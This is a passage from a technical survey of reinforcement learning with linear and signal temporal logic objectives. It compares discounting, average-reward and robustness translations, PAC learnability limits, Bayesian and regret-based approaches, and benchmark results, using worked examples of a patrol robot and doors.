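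Their solution, eventual discounting, is the measure V that Shah and colleagues later used. It pays 1 at each accepting state and applies the discount only there. A run with n visits earns 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, and multiplying this by 1 − γ gives a score of

1 − γⁿ

A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many visits, so it scores 1 however slow it is. With α = 0.9, the steady action scores 1 and the risky one 0.9, while route A scores 1 and route B 0.5. Apart from the scale of the rewards, this is Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with the second discount factor set to exactly 1.

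The score is too generous to runs that make some visits and then fail. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always makes ten visits and then stops scores 0.65, although it never satisfies the formula. It would beat a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 and otherwise makes no visits. Voloshin and colleagues limit this error with a theorem:

best possible probability − probability achieved ≤ 2 · log(1/γ) · O

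Here O is the largest expected number of visits in failed runs under any policy. If O is 50, then γ = 0.9999 keeps the loss below about 0.01, but for γ = 0.99 the bound is about 1 and guarantees nothing. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the score never underestimates the satisfaction probability.)

In a finite MDP, we need to compare only finitely many deterministic policies, so O is finite and a high enough γ selects a best policy, although the designer again can't compute how high γ must be. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that eventual discounting "preserves optimal behaviors", but Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) say in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it generally doesn't unless the discount factor is suitable. The ten-visit example supports Le and colleagues' claim.

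With infinitely many policies, O can be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers, having finite precision, can represent only finitely many policies. O is then finite, but it may still be far too large for any practical γ. They also argue that a policy selected by mistake would be hard to tell from a successful one. Suppose every round of a patrol carries a one-in-a-million risk of sliding into c. The patrol eventually fails with probability 1, after about a million rounds on average. With γ = 0.9999 it scores 0.99, so it ranks above a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.95. The robot's owner might well prefer the patrol, even though it doesn't maximise the chance of satisfying the formula.

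#### Replaying runs with a different automaton state

Voloshin and colleagues also introduced LCER, the replay method that Shah and colleagues later compared with CyclER. For Q-learning, LCER changes the automaton state for each recorded move separately, much as Shao and Kwiatkowska's method does. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, need complete runs, so LCER copies each run once for every possible starting state of the automaton and adds further copies for every point at which the automaton could have jumped.

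LCER clearly sped up learning in two grid worlds and on a continuous plane, but not in a driving simulator. Voloshin and colleagues used eventual discounting both with and without LCER, so these experiments test the replay method. They don't show whether eventual discounting finds better policies than ordinary discounting.

### Paying by the long-run average

Another approach is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. A finite delay then has no effect on the average. For "eventually at the goal", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine with two states, which gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 per step from then on. In every MDP, the average reward of a policy equals its probability of reaching the goal. Route A has an average reward of 1 whether it takes 20 steps or 200, and route B has an average reward of 0.5.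 For a safety property, the machine gives 1 per step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

Recurring tasks such as G F b are harder. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels is correct for this formula in every MDP. Such a machine must give more reward per step, by at least some fixed margin, when b is always true than when b is never true. But a run that visits b once in a million steps also satisfies the formula, and can receive almost as little reward as a run that never visits b. If one action leads to constant b with probability 0.99 and to a dead end otherwise, the agent may prefer it to an action that guarantees rare visits forever.

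#### A machine tailored to the environment

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the states and actions could solve this. Le and colleagues proved that it can, provided the machine has memory. They show why memory is necessary with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A memoryless reward is always the same for the same move. If the car visits the station once and then waits elsewhere for ever, its average reward is the same as if it had waited there from the start, because one visit does not change an average over infinitely many steps. No memoryless reward can therefore distinguish the two policies, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward only while the count is one.

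Le and colleagues' general construction uses accepting end components, the parts of the product in which an agent can stay for ever and satisfy the formula. If every step inside such a component earned a reward of 1, the patrol robot could earn the full reward by waiting at a. They therefore choose smaller components with only one permitted action in each state, so that an agent that keeps taking these actions satisfies the formula with probability 1. The reward machine gives 1 per step while the agent follows them, and nothing more once it deviates. A slow patrol then earns as much as a fast one, and waiting at a earns nothing in the long run.

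To choose these components, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer does not know which are possible, the machine records the transitions seen so far in the run and bases the rewards on that record. After a deviation, it can start giving rewards again only if a new transition appears.

For example, suppose the patrol robot always takes the wet shortcut and has not yet slid into c. The record contains no evidence that the shortcut is dangerous, so the machine may give the robot a reward of 1 per step. But over an infinite run, the robot slides into c with probability 1 and gets no reward afterwards. Its average reward is therefore 0, the same as its probability of satisfying the formula.

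This translation needs no parameter, and it is robust in the sense that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues' theorem about discounted rewards, because small changes in the transition probabilities can completely change which policy has the best average reward, just as they can change which policy is most likely to satisfy a formula.

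The main drawback is that the machine can be exponentially large. The patrol has 1,500 pairs of product state and action. If each pair had two possible outcomes, there would be 3,000 transitions and 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton. The proofs also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can observe its state.

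#### Learning without knowing the threshold

Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². Every finite MDP has a threshold discount factor above which the optimal policies for discounted reward are also optimal for average reward. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and every policy the algorithm returns from some round onwards is optimal.

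With the two-state machine, the algorithm selects route A in successful rounds from round 30 onward if the route takes 20 steps, and from round 290 onward if it takes 200. An engineer who doesn't know the route's length can't tell whether the algorithm has passed the relevant round.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) object that discount factors give little indication of when a best policy will emerge, and that Le and colleagues never implemented their method. Their algorithm uses no rewards. In stage k, it guesses that the minimum transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, simulates the environment as many times as that guess requires, and computes a policy from cautious estimates of the transition probabilities. It also halves its tolerance and failure probability at each stage.

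Once the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best policies, each stage returns an exactly optimal policy unless it fails. If the minimum probability is 0.01 and the gap is 0.001, this holds from stage 10 onwards. The starting stage now depends on properties of the environment that have a clear meaning, but the engineer usually doesn't know them either. On standard benchmarks, optimal policies emerged quickly.

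Palasamudram and colleagues say that any such algorithm for reachability also yields one for LTL, through a reduction similar to the one in LCP. The learner would still have to discover which product states to aim for, because that depends on which transitions are possible.

#### Tasks that can always recover

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, get a simpler translation by restricting both the formula and the environment. The formula must be an absolute liveness formula, which remains true whatever finite sequence of events comes first. "Visit a and b again and again" meets this condition, but the full patrol formula doesn't, because entering c once violates it permanently. Putting "eventually" in front of the patrol formula makes it an absolute liveness formula, but the new formula allows any finite number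 of entries into c.

The environment must be communicating, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state. Kazemi and colleagues extend the result to weakly communicating environments, where some states may not be mutually reachable. In a communicating environment, the probability of satisfying an absolute liveness formula is either 0 or 1. The agent never has to choose between a slow, certain route and a quick, risky one, because it can recover from any mistake. The dead ends in route B and in Alur and colleagues' proof for G F b make those environments non-communicating.

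Adding an automaton can create a dead end even where the environment has none, for example if the automaton enters a state it can never leave. Kazemi and colleagues construct the reward machine so that the agent can always recover from such a state, which lets it learn in one continuous run without resets. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in this setting, even where earlier methods failed.

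### Changing what counts as success

Other researchers change the meaning of the formula so that it fits the reward. In discounted LTL, early events count for more than late ones. Suppose reaching the goal after n steps counts as 0.95ⁿ of a success. Route B is then better than the 20-step route A by definition, so a learner that picks it is correct. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that small changes in the transition probabilities have only small effects under this logic, so PAC learning is possible without extra assumptions. If every operator in a formula has the same discount factor, the formula also translates into a finite reward machine.

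This definition is sensible when speed matters. It is less suitable for "never enter c", because a collision next year would count for less than a collision today.

#### Finite runs and deadlines

The problem can remain even when the task is written in LTLf. Palasamudram and colleagues note that LTLf goals can be expressed as reachability goals. If the agent has no time limit, an ordinary discounted reward still favours route B over a long route A.

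With a fixed deadline, maximising reward does maximise the chance of satisfying the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a designer can achieve this by giving a reward of 1 after exactly H steps if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. Every successful run earns its reward at the same time, so discounting cannot change how the policies rank. With H = 250 and γ = 0.99, a 200-step route A is worth 0.08 and route B 0.04. With H = 100, route A can't finish in time and B becomes the better choice, so the deadline has to be part of what the designer wants.

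#### Rewarding the margin

Signal temporal logic has a numerical score called robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation. For "always stay out of c", the score could be the robot's smallest distance from c during the run, counted as negative if the robot enters c. This score gives a learner much more information than a reward of 0 or 1, because it also measures how close a failed run was to success.

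*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses this score to train agents on tasks written as trees. The leaves are formulas in signal temporal logic, and the branches combine them, for example by requiring one task after another or any three out of five. After each step, the agent receives the change in the robustness of the run so far. The agent cannot undo a broken safety rule, so later changes in robustness might give it no reason to leave the forbidden area. The reward therefore includes a separate penalty for each step spent in violation.

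They prove that maximising this reward is the same as maximising the expected value of U, the final margin minus any safety penalties. U is never positive for a run that violates the specification. If U* is the highest value that any feasible run can achieve, then

satisfaction probability ≥ (expected U) / U*

If the environment is deterministic and almost every starting state has a run with positive U, every optimal policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. This can fail in a random environment, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge. Suppose a narrow lane always keeps the robot 0.1 metres from c. A wide lane keeps it 1 metre away with probability 0.8, but otherwise the robot slides 0.01 metres into c for one step. Without a penalty, the expected margin is 0.1 in the narrow lane and 0.798 in the wide lane. A policy that maximises expected reward therefore takes the wide lane,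 although only the narrow lane always satisfies the specification.

The bound is correct for both lanes, but for the narrow one it guarantees a probability of only about 10 per cent, when the true probability is 100 per cent. A penalty weight above about 349 would reverse the choice in this example. If the slide were shallower, the weight would have to be higher, so the designer again needs a parameter that depends on the environment.

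In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) avoid expected robustness for this reason. They maximise the satisfaction probability, and account for the margin by assuming small random errors in the robot's measurements. A robot that passes very close to c is then likely to fail under some of these errors. They state that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their simulations, the policies had higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness scores than those trained on robustness.

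### Which translations keep the meaning

The table sorts the objectives by whether the best policy for the reward is also a best policy for the original formula.

| Objective | Same best policy? | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at a fixed deadline | Yes | The formula must have a deadline |
| Average reward for reachability or safety | Yes | Two-state reward machine |
| Average reward for any LTL formula | Yes | Finite MDP; the machine may be exponentially large |
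| Average reward for absolute liveness | Yes | Communicating or weakly communicating MDP |
| Random ending, two discount factors or eventual discounting | Above a threshold | The threshold depends on unknown transition probabilities |
| One discount factor at every step | Not in every MDP | Any choice fails for some transition probabilities |
| Discounted LTL | Not necessarily | It redefines success to favour early events |
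| Expected robustness | Not necessarily in random environments | It rewards the size of the margin |

For methods with a threshold, an engineer can raise the parameter and see whether the learned policy changes, but an unchanged policy is only weak evidence that the parameter is high enough. If route A takes 200 steps, the best policy under ordinary discounting takes route B at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.995. It switches to route A only at about 0.9965, and if route A took 2,000 steps, it would switch at about 0.99965.

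## Can any guarantee follow from finite experience?

Even when the best policy for a reward is also the best policy for the formula, a learner has to find it from a limited number of trials. An engineer limited to a million training steps would like to know in advance how good the resulting policy will be. For most temporal-logic formulas, no algorithm can provide a useful guarantee unless the engineer already knows something about the environment.

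### What a PAC guarantee promises

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, adapt the PAC-MDP framework, the usual standard for sample sizes in RL, to LTL. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε above 0 and a failure probability δ between 0 and 1. The algorithm takes N samples and returns a policy π, which must meet the condition

P( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

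Here V(π) is the satisfaction probability of π, V* is the highest satisfaction probability of any policy, and P is the probability over the random samples. With ε and δ both at 0.05, training must have at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a policy whose satisfaction probability is within five percentage points of V*.

N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, and Yang and colleagues require it to grow only polynomially in all of these except the formula. But the same N must work in every environment of that size, whatever its transition probabilities and labels. The learner can therefore decide when to stop without knowing the probabilities, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out.

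Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. This excludes F a, G ¬c and the patrol formula. Non-finitary formulas are not PAC-learnable even when the learner has a generative model, which lets it sample any action in any state any number of times.

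### Two buildings that look the same

The proof compares two environments that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose the patrol robot stands between a north door and a south door and has to satisfy F a. Each push opens the door with a low probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In one building, the north door leads to a and the south door leads to a room with no exit. In the other, the rooms are swapped. A policy that always pushes the north door satisfies F a with probability 1 in the first building and 0 in the second.

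Until a door opens during training, both buildings produce exactly the same data. The chance that N pushes open a door at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.001, the chance that a door opens is 63 per cent after 1,000 pushes and reaches 95 per cent after 2,995. If p is one in a million, 2,995 pushes open a door only 0.3 per cent of the time, so the learner almost always has to guess, and half of its guesses are wrong. Because p is unknown, the learner can't determine that 2,995 pushes were too few. Raising N doesn't help, because for any N there is a p so small that N pushes will probably not open a door.

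The resulting lower bound is

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

The factor of 2 appears because a learner that has seen nothing still guesses correctly half the time. With δ at 0.05, the bound is 2,302 pushes for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as p falls, even though the numbers of states and actions stay the same. As Jothimurugan and colleagues stress, this rules out every sample-size function of ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not only polynomial ones.

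The example of the two buildings also applies to safety formulas. If the room with no exit is labelled c, a robot that always pushes the correct door satisfies G ¬c with probability 1, but the learner has the same trouble identifying that door.

Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a repeating run that, after any number of repetitions, can still continue in a way that changes whether it satisfies the formula. For example, a robot that circles through b forever satisfies G F b, but after any number of rounds it could still leave b for good. They enlarge the two environments so that each failed push adds one repetition, one door continues the repetition, and the other leads to the continuation that changes the result. An algorithm that could learn the formula would then also solve the original door problem.

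They also tested three existing methods for LTL, including Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. In the two-building environment, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave each learner between 10 and 100,000 samples. For every p, enough samples produced a near-optimal policy almost every time, but the number needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. They call this growth exponential, but because they reduced p by a constant factor at each step, growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would look much the same.

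### Why discounting and deadlines make learning easier

Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 on reaching a, the discount factor is 0.99, and p is one in a million. Pushing the correct door is then worth about 0.0001, and pushing the wrong one 0. A learner with a tolerance of 0.05 can ignore the doors, because an event this rare usually comes too late to earn much. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the difference as one of robustness. A small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly but can change a satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

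Yang and colleagues conjecture that a reward that matches an LTL formula only in the limit of some parameter is PAC-learnable when that parameter is fixed. This is plausible for the scheme with two discount factors, which discounts every push. It can't be true of the random-ending scheme without further discounting, because the correct door is worth 1 and the wrong door 0, however rarely they open. Even where the conjecture holds, the guarantee covers only the reward, not the formula, so a policy that pushes the wrong door forever can be near-optimal for the reward and never reach a.

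Adding a deadline changes the formula. Suppose the robot must reach a within 200 pushes, and the tolerance is again 0.05. If p is at most 0.00025, even the best policy succeeds no more than 5 per cent of the time, so every policy is within the tolerance of the best. The learner only has to detect a door that opens more often than that, which it can do in about 12,000 pushes with 95 per cent probability. The number of pushes needed depends on the deadline, the tolerance and the confidence, but not on the true p. For a deadline of 20,000 pushes, it rises to about 1.2 million.

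Yang and colleagues prove the general result by adding progress on the formula to the state. This turns the task into maximising reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

### What extra knowledge buys

The impossibility theorem applies only to guarantees that must hold with one sample size in every environment. An engineer who can rule out some environments in advance may therefore still get a guarantee.

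#### The smallest transition probability

If an engineer knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.001, and 2,995 pushes on one door all fail to open it, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it never opens. Yang and colleagues credit a 2014 method by Brázdil and colleagues with a guarantee of this kind, and Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger gave another in 2019. Voloshin and colleagues' planner and some robust shields also rely on this minimum probability.

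The general bounds are much larger than the door example suggests. Palasamudram and colleagues, who build on the 2019 method, require the learner to sample each relevant action at least

32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε² · p²ʳ)

times. Here p is a lower bound on the minimum transition probability and δ_P is the permitted chance of a wrong estimate for each transition. The number r is a horizon long enough that allowing more steps would raise the chance of success by at most ε/4. For doors that open once in 1,000 pushes and a tolerance of 0.1, r is about 3,700, and the bound is a number with more than 22,000 digits. A few thousand pushes would be enough in reality. The theorem establishes that a finite sample size exists, but nobody could use this one as a training budget.

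The designer of a randomised network protocol may know the minimum transition probability, because the program generates its own random numbers. An engineer has no such figure for a warehouse floor. The engineer can ignore any outcome rarer than one in 1,000, but the guarantee then applies only to a floor where such outcomes never happen.

#### The possible transitions and the time to settle

Fu and Topcu (2014) published an early PAC result for temporal logic. Jothimurugan and colleagues list the method among those that assume the learner knows which transitions are possible. Yang and colleagues write that its sample size depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, which is also generally unknown.

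A list of possible transitions is not enough, as the doors example shows. Suppose either door can lead to either room, but the north door leads to room a nine times out of ten and the south door only once in ten. The two doors have the same possible outcomes, so the learner still has to wait for them to open before it can tell which is better. A known limit on the average waiting time solves this. If the engineer knows that a robot needs at most 1,000 pushes on average to get through a door, then p, the probability that a push opens the door, must be at least 0.001.

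Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use a related quantity, the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the robot's position no longer depends on where it started. Engineers might estimate the mixing time from the logs of a robot already in service, but those logs record its behavior under the old controller, and a new policy may use parts of the floor where mixing takes longer.

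#### The expected length of a successful run

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) assume a bound on the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it. If, for example, the average is at most 1,000 steps, no more than 5 per cent of successful runs can take longer than 20,000. Adding a deadline of 20,000 steps therefore makes the task finitary while lowering the satisfaction probability by at most five percentage points.

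This is probably the easiest of these quantities to estimate, since a warehouse manager, for example, knows roughly how long deliveries take. But the bound has to hold for a policy close to the best, and nobody has seen such a policy before training. If the best policy waits a very long time for a rare opportunity, the manager can't learn about that wait from past deliveries.

#### A prior over environments

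In Bayesian RL, the designer starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible environment, and the agent updates it after every move. Suppose the designer considers door probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a million equally likely. After 2,995 pushes, the chance that a door has opened is about 48 per cent. An agent that guesses when no door has opened would pick the correct door about 74 per cent of the time overall. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 1.6 million pushes.

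A prior gives a figure before training, but that figure is an average over the buildings the engineer had in mind. In a building where the doors open once in a million pushes, the learner still does little better than a coin toss after 2,995 pushes.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) applies this idea to LTL. The agent plans over combinations of its position, the automaton state and its current beliefs. Before each move, it draws possible environments from those beliefs and simulates what might follow in each. An exact solution would be Bayes-optimal, meaning it would earn the highest expected reward under the prior, including the benefit of what the agent learns along the way. The program only approximates this solution, and Hau and Abate prove no bound on the number of samples.

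They compared it with LCRL, the model-free method that rewards visits to accepting sets. On a slippery ten-by-ten grid, the agent had to visit two locations repeatedly, as the patrol robot does. The Bayesian agent completed 4.54 cycles on average after 300 training episodes, and LCRL completed 3.94 after 400. The difference of 0.60 is about as large as the reported spreads, 0.54 and 0.63, so the evidence for a better final policy is weak here. On a task that combined two goals with an area to avoid, the satisfaction rate was 99.4 per cent for the Bayesian agent after 75 episodes and 96.8 per cent for LCRL after 125.

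The learned model can also make training safer. In a cautious version, the agent takes its second choice if the model predicts that its first choice is too likely to violate the formula. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. The reduction is modest because the agent looks only one step ahead and the model can't predict a danger it hasn't yet learned about.

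### Promises that ask for less

An algorithm can also avoid the theorem by giving a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe the guarantee from Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger's method as best-effort. The user sets a time limit, and the program returns a policy and the smallest ε it can prove for it. That ε may be 1, which every policy satisfies. In the example of the two buildings, the program can't prove a smaller ε if no door has opened during its run.

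#### Regret

Regret is the total satisfaction probability that a learner loses, over all episodes, by not using the best policy. An algorithm is regret-free if its average regret per episode tends to 0. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) developed such an algorithm for LTL. Regret includes losses during training, which PAC and asymptotic guarantees for the final policy leave out.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may use bad policies infinitely often. For example, a learner could fail completely in every episode whose number is a perfect square. It would fail in 100 of the first 10,000 episodes and 1,000 of the first million, so its average loss would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and continue towards 0, even though it would never stop failing.

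A regret bound can't avoid the impossibility theorem either. If an engineer could calculate, from known quantities alone, how many steps it takes for average regret to fall below any chosen level, then a policy picked at random from those used so far would probably be near-optimal. That would be a PAC guarantee, which the theorem rules out for formulas that are not finitary. Any regret bound for such a formula must therefore depend on something unknown, or count episodes whose length has no known limit.

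#### Optimality in the limit

An asymptotic guarantee, such as the one for Le and colleagues' average-reward algorithm, covers only the limit of endless training.

*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies formulas that a finite run can confirm, such as F (a ∧ F b). It proves that its algorithm stops at an optimal policy after finitely many policy improvements, but each improvement requires exact values for the current policy, and learning those exactly from samples takes infinitely many visits to the relevant states.

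Xuan and Wang's method addresses a fault in learning without discounting. Suppose one action leaves the agent where it is, and another reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and a dead end otherwise. The value of staying only has to equal the larger of itself and 0.5, so any number from 0.5 upwards satisfies the equation. A learner can settle on 0.9 and stay for ever, although staying never reaches the goal. Xuan and Wang therefore first estimate a discounted value for each state and set the state's value to 0 if the estimate is below a small threshold. They then learn the other values without discounting.

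For an exact result, the threshold must be lower than every positive discounted value, and those values again depend on the unknown environment. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.001. A door that opens once in 1,000 pushes then has a value of about 0.019, which is above the threshold. A door that opens once in a million pushes has a value of about 0.00002, so the algorithm would treat it as if it could never open.

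In the experiment, on a small grid with 60 product states, the best policy had a satisfaction probability of 0.780, and another policy had 0.675. Under ordinary discounting, the worse policy had the much higher value, 0.404 against 0.017. The algorithm found the best policy after seven improvements.

Xuan and Wang also consider a version of the algorithm that uses finitely many samples and stops when no single change of action appears to raise the value by more than a small amount. This limits how much the robot could gain by changing its action once, but not how far its policy falls short of the best one. If the robot always pushes the wrong door, pushing the correct one just once raises its chance of reaching a by only p. If p is one in a million, the algorithm could stop with this policy, although always pushing the correct door would raise the chance from 0 to 1.

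### Halving the guess at every stage

In stage k of Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm, the guessed minimum transition probability, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability are all 1/2ᵏ.

Within each stage, the algorithm calculates a lower and an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability. It subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency, then counts the probability left unassigned as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. Suppose an action reached the goal in 900 of 1,000 trials and a dead end in the other 100. A margin of 0.043 reduces the frequencies to 0.857 and 0.057 and leaves 0.086 unassigned, so the bounds are 0.857 and 0.943.

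Loops need separate treatment. If the robot can circle for ever among a few states, the upper bound there may stay at 1 for no good reason. The algorithm merges such states into one, and if they contain no goal and no way out, it sets both bounds to 0. To conclude that an exit doesn't exist, it needs at least

ln(δ_C) / ln(1 − 1/2ᵏ)

trials of each action, where δ_C is the permitted chance of missing an exit. This is the calculation from the doors, with the guess in place of the true probability.

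#### Why only finitely many stages fail

A stage returns an exactly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ once the guess is no higher than the true minimum and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. This gap is always positive because the algorithm considers only the finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state.

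Suppose both conditions hold from stage 10. The probability that any later stage fails, including stage 10 itself, is at most

1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/512

With probability above 99.8 per cent, every policy from then on is optimal. More generally, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, as in Le and colleagues' algorithm, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. If the permitted failure probability stayed at 5 per cent, the proof would allow about one stage in 20 to fail indefinitely. Repeatedly halving it also gives a stronger guarantee than ordinary asymptotic convergence, which allows the policies to keep approaching the best one without reaching it.

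Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap for environments whose probabilities are fractions:

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest common denominator needed for the outcome probabilities of any one action. An engineer who knew D could calculate a late enough stage in advance. With ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, that would be stage 193. The true gap is usually far larger, but calculating it requires knowing the environment.

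#### The nine benchmarks

They ran the algorithm ten times on each of nine standard verification models. The table gives the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, the stage at which the learned policy settled, and the number of samples used by then.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions seen | Best probability | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 71.4% | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
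| Consensus 2 | 272 | 98.4% | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Pacman | 498 | 48.4% | 0.55 | 7 | 10.0 million |
| Firewire | 623 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 2 | 3.4 million |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 12.9% | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Dining Philosophers | 956 | 35.4% | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 92.5% | 0.50 | 2 | 569 million |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |

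The policies settled at a median of stage 2, and in Rabin 3 the algorithm needed to see only 2 per cent of the transitions. Zeroconf adds no evidence because no policy can reach its goal, which makes every policy optimal. Several of the other models describe protocols that toss virtual coins, so their smallest probabilities may not be far below the stage 2 guess of 1/4. That would help explain the early success. For doors that open once in a million pushes, the guess is not low enough until stage 20.

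The theorem doesn't cover the program that produced these results. The proof uses sample sizes that Palasamudram and colleagues call "astronomically large", so the program uses much smaller ones that grow with the square of the stage number. It also detects loops by a rule of thumb and stops when the bounds no longer improve enough.

### Why the user never learns that the decisive stage has come

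The researchers knew the best probability for each benchmark, so they could see that the policies had converged to it. A user in an unknown environment sees only the two bounds. In the Dining Philosophers model, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so for about 14 stages a user would have had no evidence that the policy was optimal.

Bounds that do converge may be wrong. Suppose the program reaches stage 10 in the building with one-in-a-million doors. It tries each door often enough to rule out an opening probability of 1/1,024, and probably neither door opens. It then treats the robot as stuck and sets both bounds to 0. The user sees the bounds agree exactly, ten stages too early, although the best policy reaches a with probability 1.

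A better algorithm can't remove this problem entirely. In Jothimurugan and colleagues' four-state example, the agent can gamble on a 0.5 chance of reaching the goal, or wait for an opportunity that arises with probability ε at each step. If ε is 0, the gamble is best. Suppose that in this case an algorithm returns gambling as near-optimal within a million steps, with 95 per cent probability. If ε were one in a billion, the training data would be identical at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so the algorithm would return the same result almost as often. That result would be wrong, because waiting would reach the goal with probability 1.

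An algorithm that is rarely wrong will therefore never return a recommendation in some environments. If the task had a deadline of 200 steps, the algorithm could safely recommend the gamble, because waiting would succeed with a probability of at most one in five million.

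## Do the methods work on larger tasks?

The convergence proofs for LTL rewards cover environments with finitely many states, which the learner visits repeatedly. A walking robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so researchers train neural networks instead and measure the results in trial runs. The robots in the experiments below are all simulated.

### Why a learner may never find a reward

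An accepting transition usually comes at the end of a round, so an agent that completes only part of a round earns no reward. If a task has five stages and an untrained robot has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each one, only one episode in 100,000 earns a reward on average. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, point out that an agent may reach several intermediate automaton states by chance and still have no way to tell which are useful. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' tasks, the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of the 192 gives a reward.

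One remedy is to split the formula into subtasks. DiRL, an algorithm by Jothimurugan and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each subtask and can reward the robot at the end of every stage. In the five-stage example, a learner that practises each stage from where the previous one ends would earn a reward in one attempt out of ten. But the errors of the separate policies add up, so five policies that each succeed 98 per cent of the time complete the whole task only about 90 per cent of the time.

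Bagatella and colleagues keep a single policy and reward progress through the automaton, as CyclER does. Their method, DRL², first assumes that the automaton moves at random between neighbouring states. If it is equally likely to stay, advance or fail at each step, it has a 1/2 chance of reaching acceptance before failing when it is one step away, and a 1/4 chance when it is two steps away. The agent earns a bonus based on the difference between these chances when it moves from two steps away to one, and loses the same amount if it moves back, so it gains nothing by moving back and forth. As training continues, DRL² replaces the assumed probabilities with estimates from the agent's own runs. Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy optimal with these bonuses is also optimal without them, provided that it keeps returning to accepting states.

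### Using gradients from the simulator

Bozkurt and colleagues address the same problem with a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in an action would alter everything that follows. They illustrate the difficulty with a car that approaches a parking area at 10 metres per second. The parking area lies between 10 and 20 metres ahead, with grass beyond it that the car must never enter. If the car decelerates at a constant rate a, it stops after 50/a metres, so it satisfies the formula only if a is between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. Outside this range, the expected reward changes so little with a that noise can easily cause the learner to adjust a in the wrong direction.

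Ordinary labels switch abruptly between true and false, which leaves the simulator with no slope to calculate. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore treat a proposition of the form g(s) > 0 as true with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g(s)))

The program then keeps a probability for each automaton state instead of a single current state, and the reward becomes a smooth function of the robot's actions.

The experiments tested this on a cart with a pole and on three robots with legs, for 100 million steps and with five random seeds (independent training runs). The legged robots had to keep their torsos above a critical height at all times, repeatedly rise above a slightly higher level, and at some point reach a set speed and later stop. The experiments compared two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with two that do not, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC).

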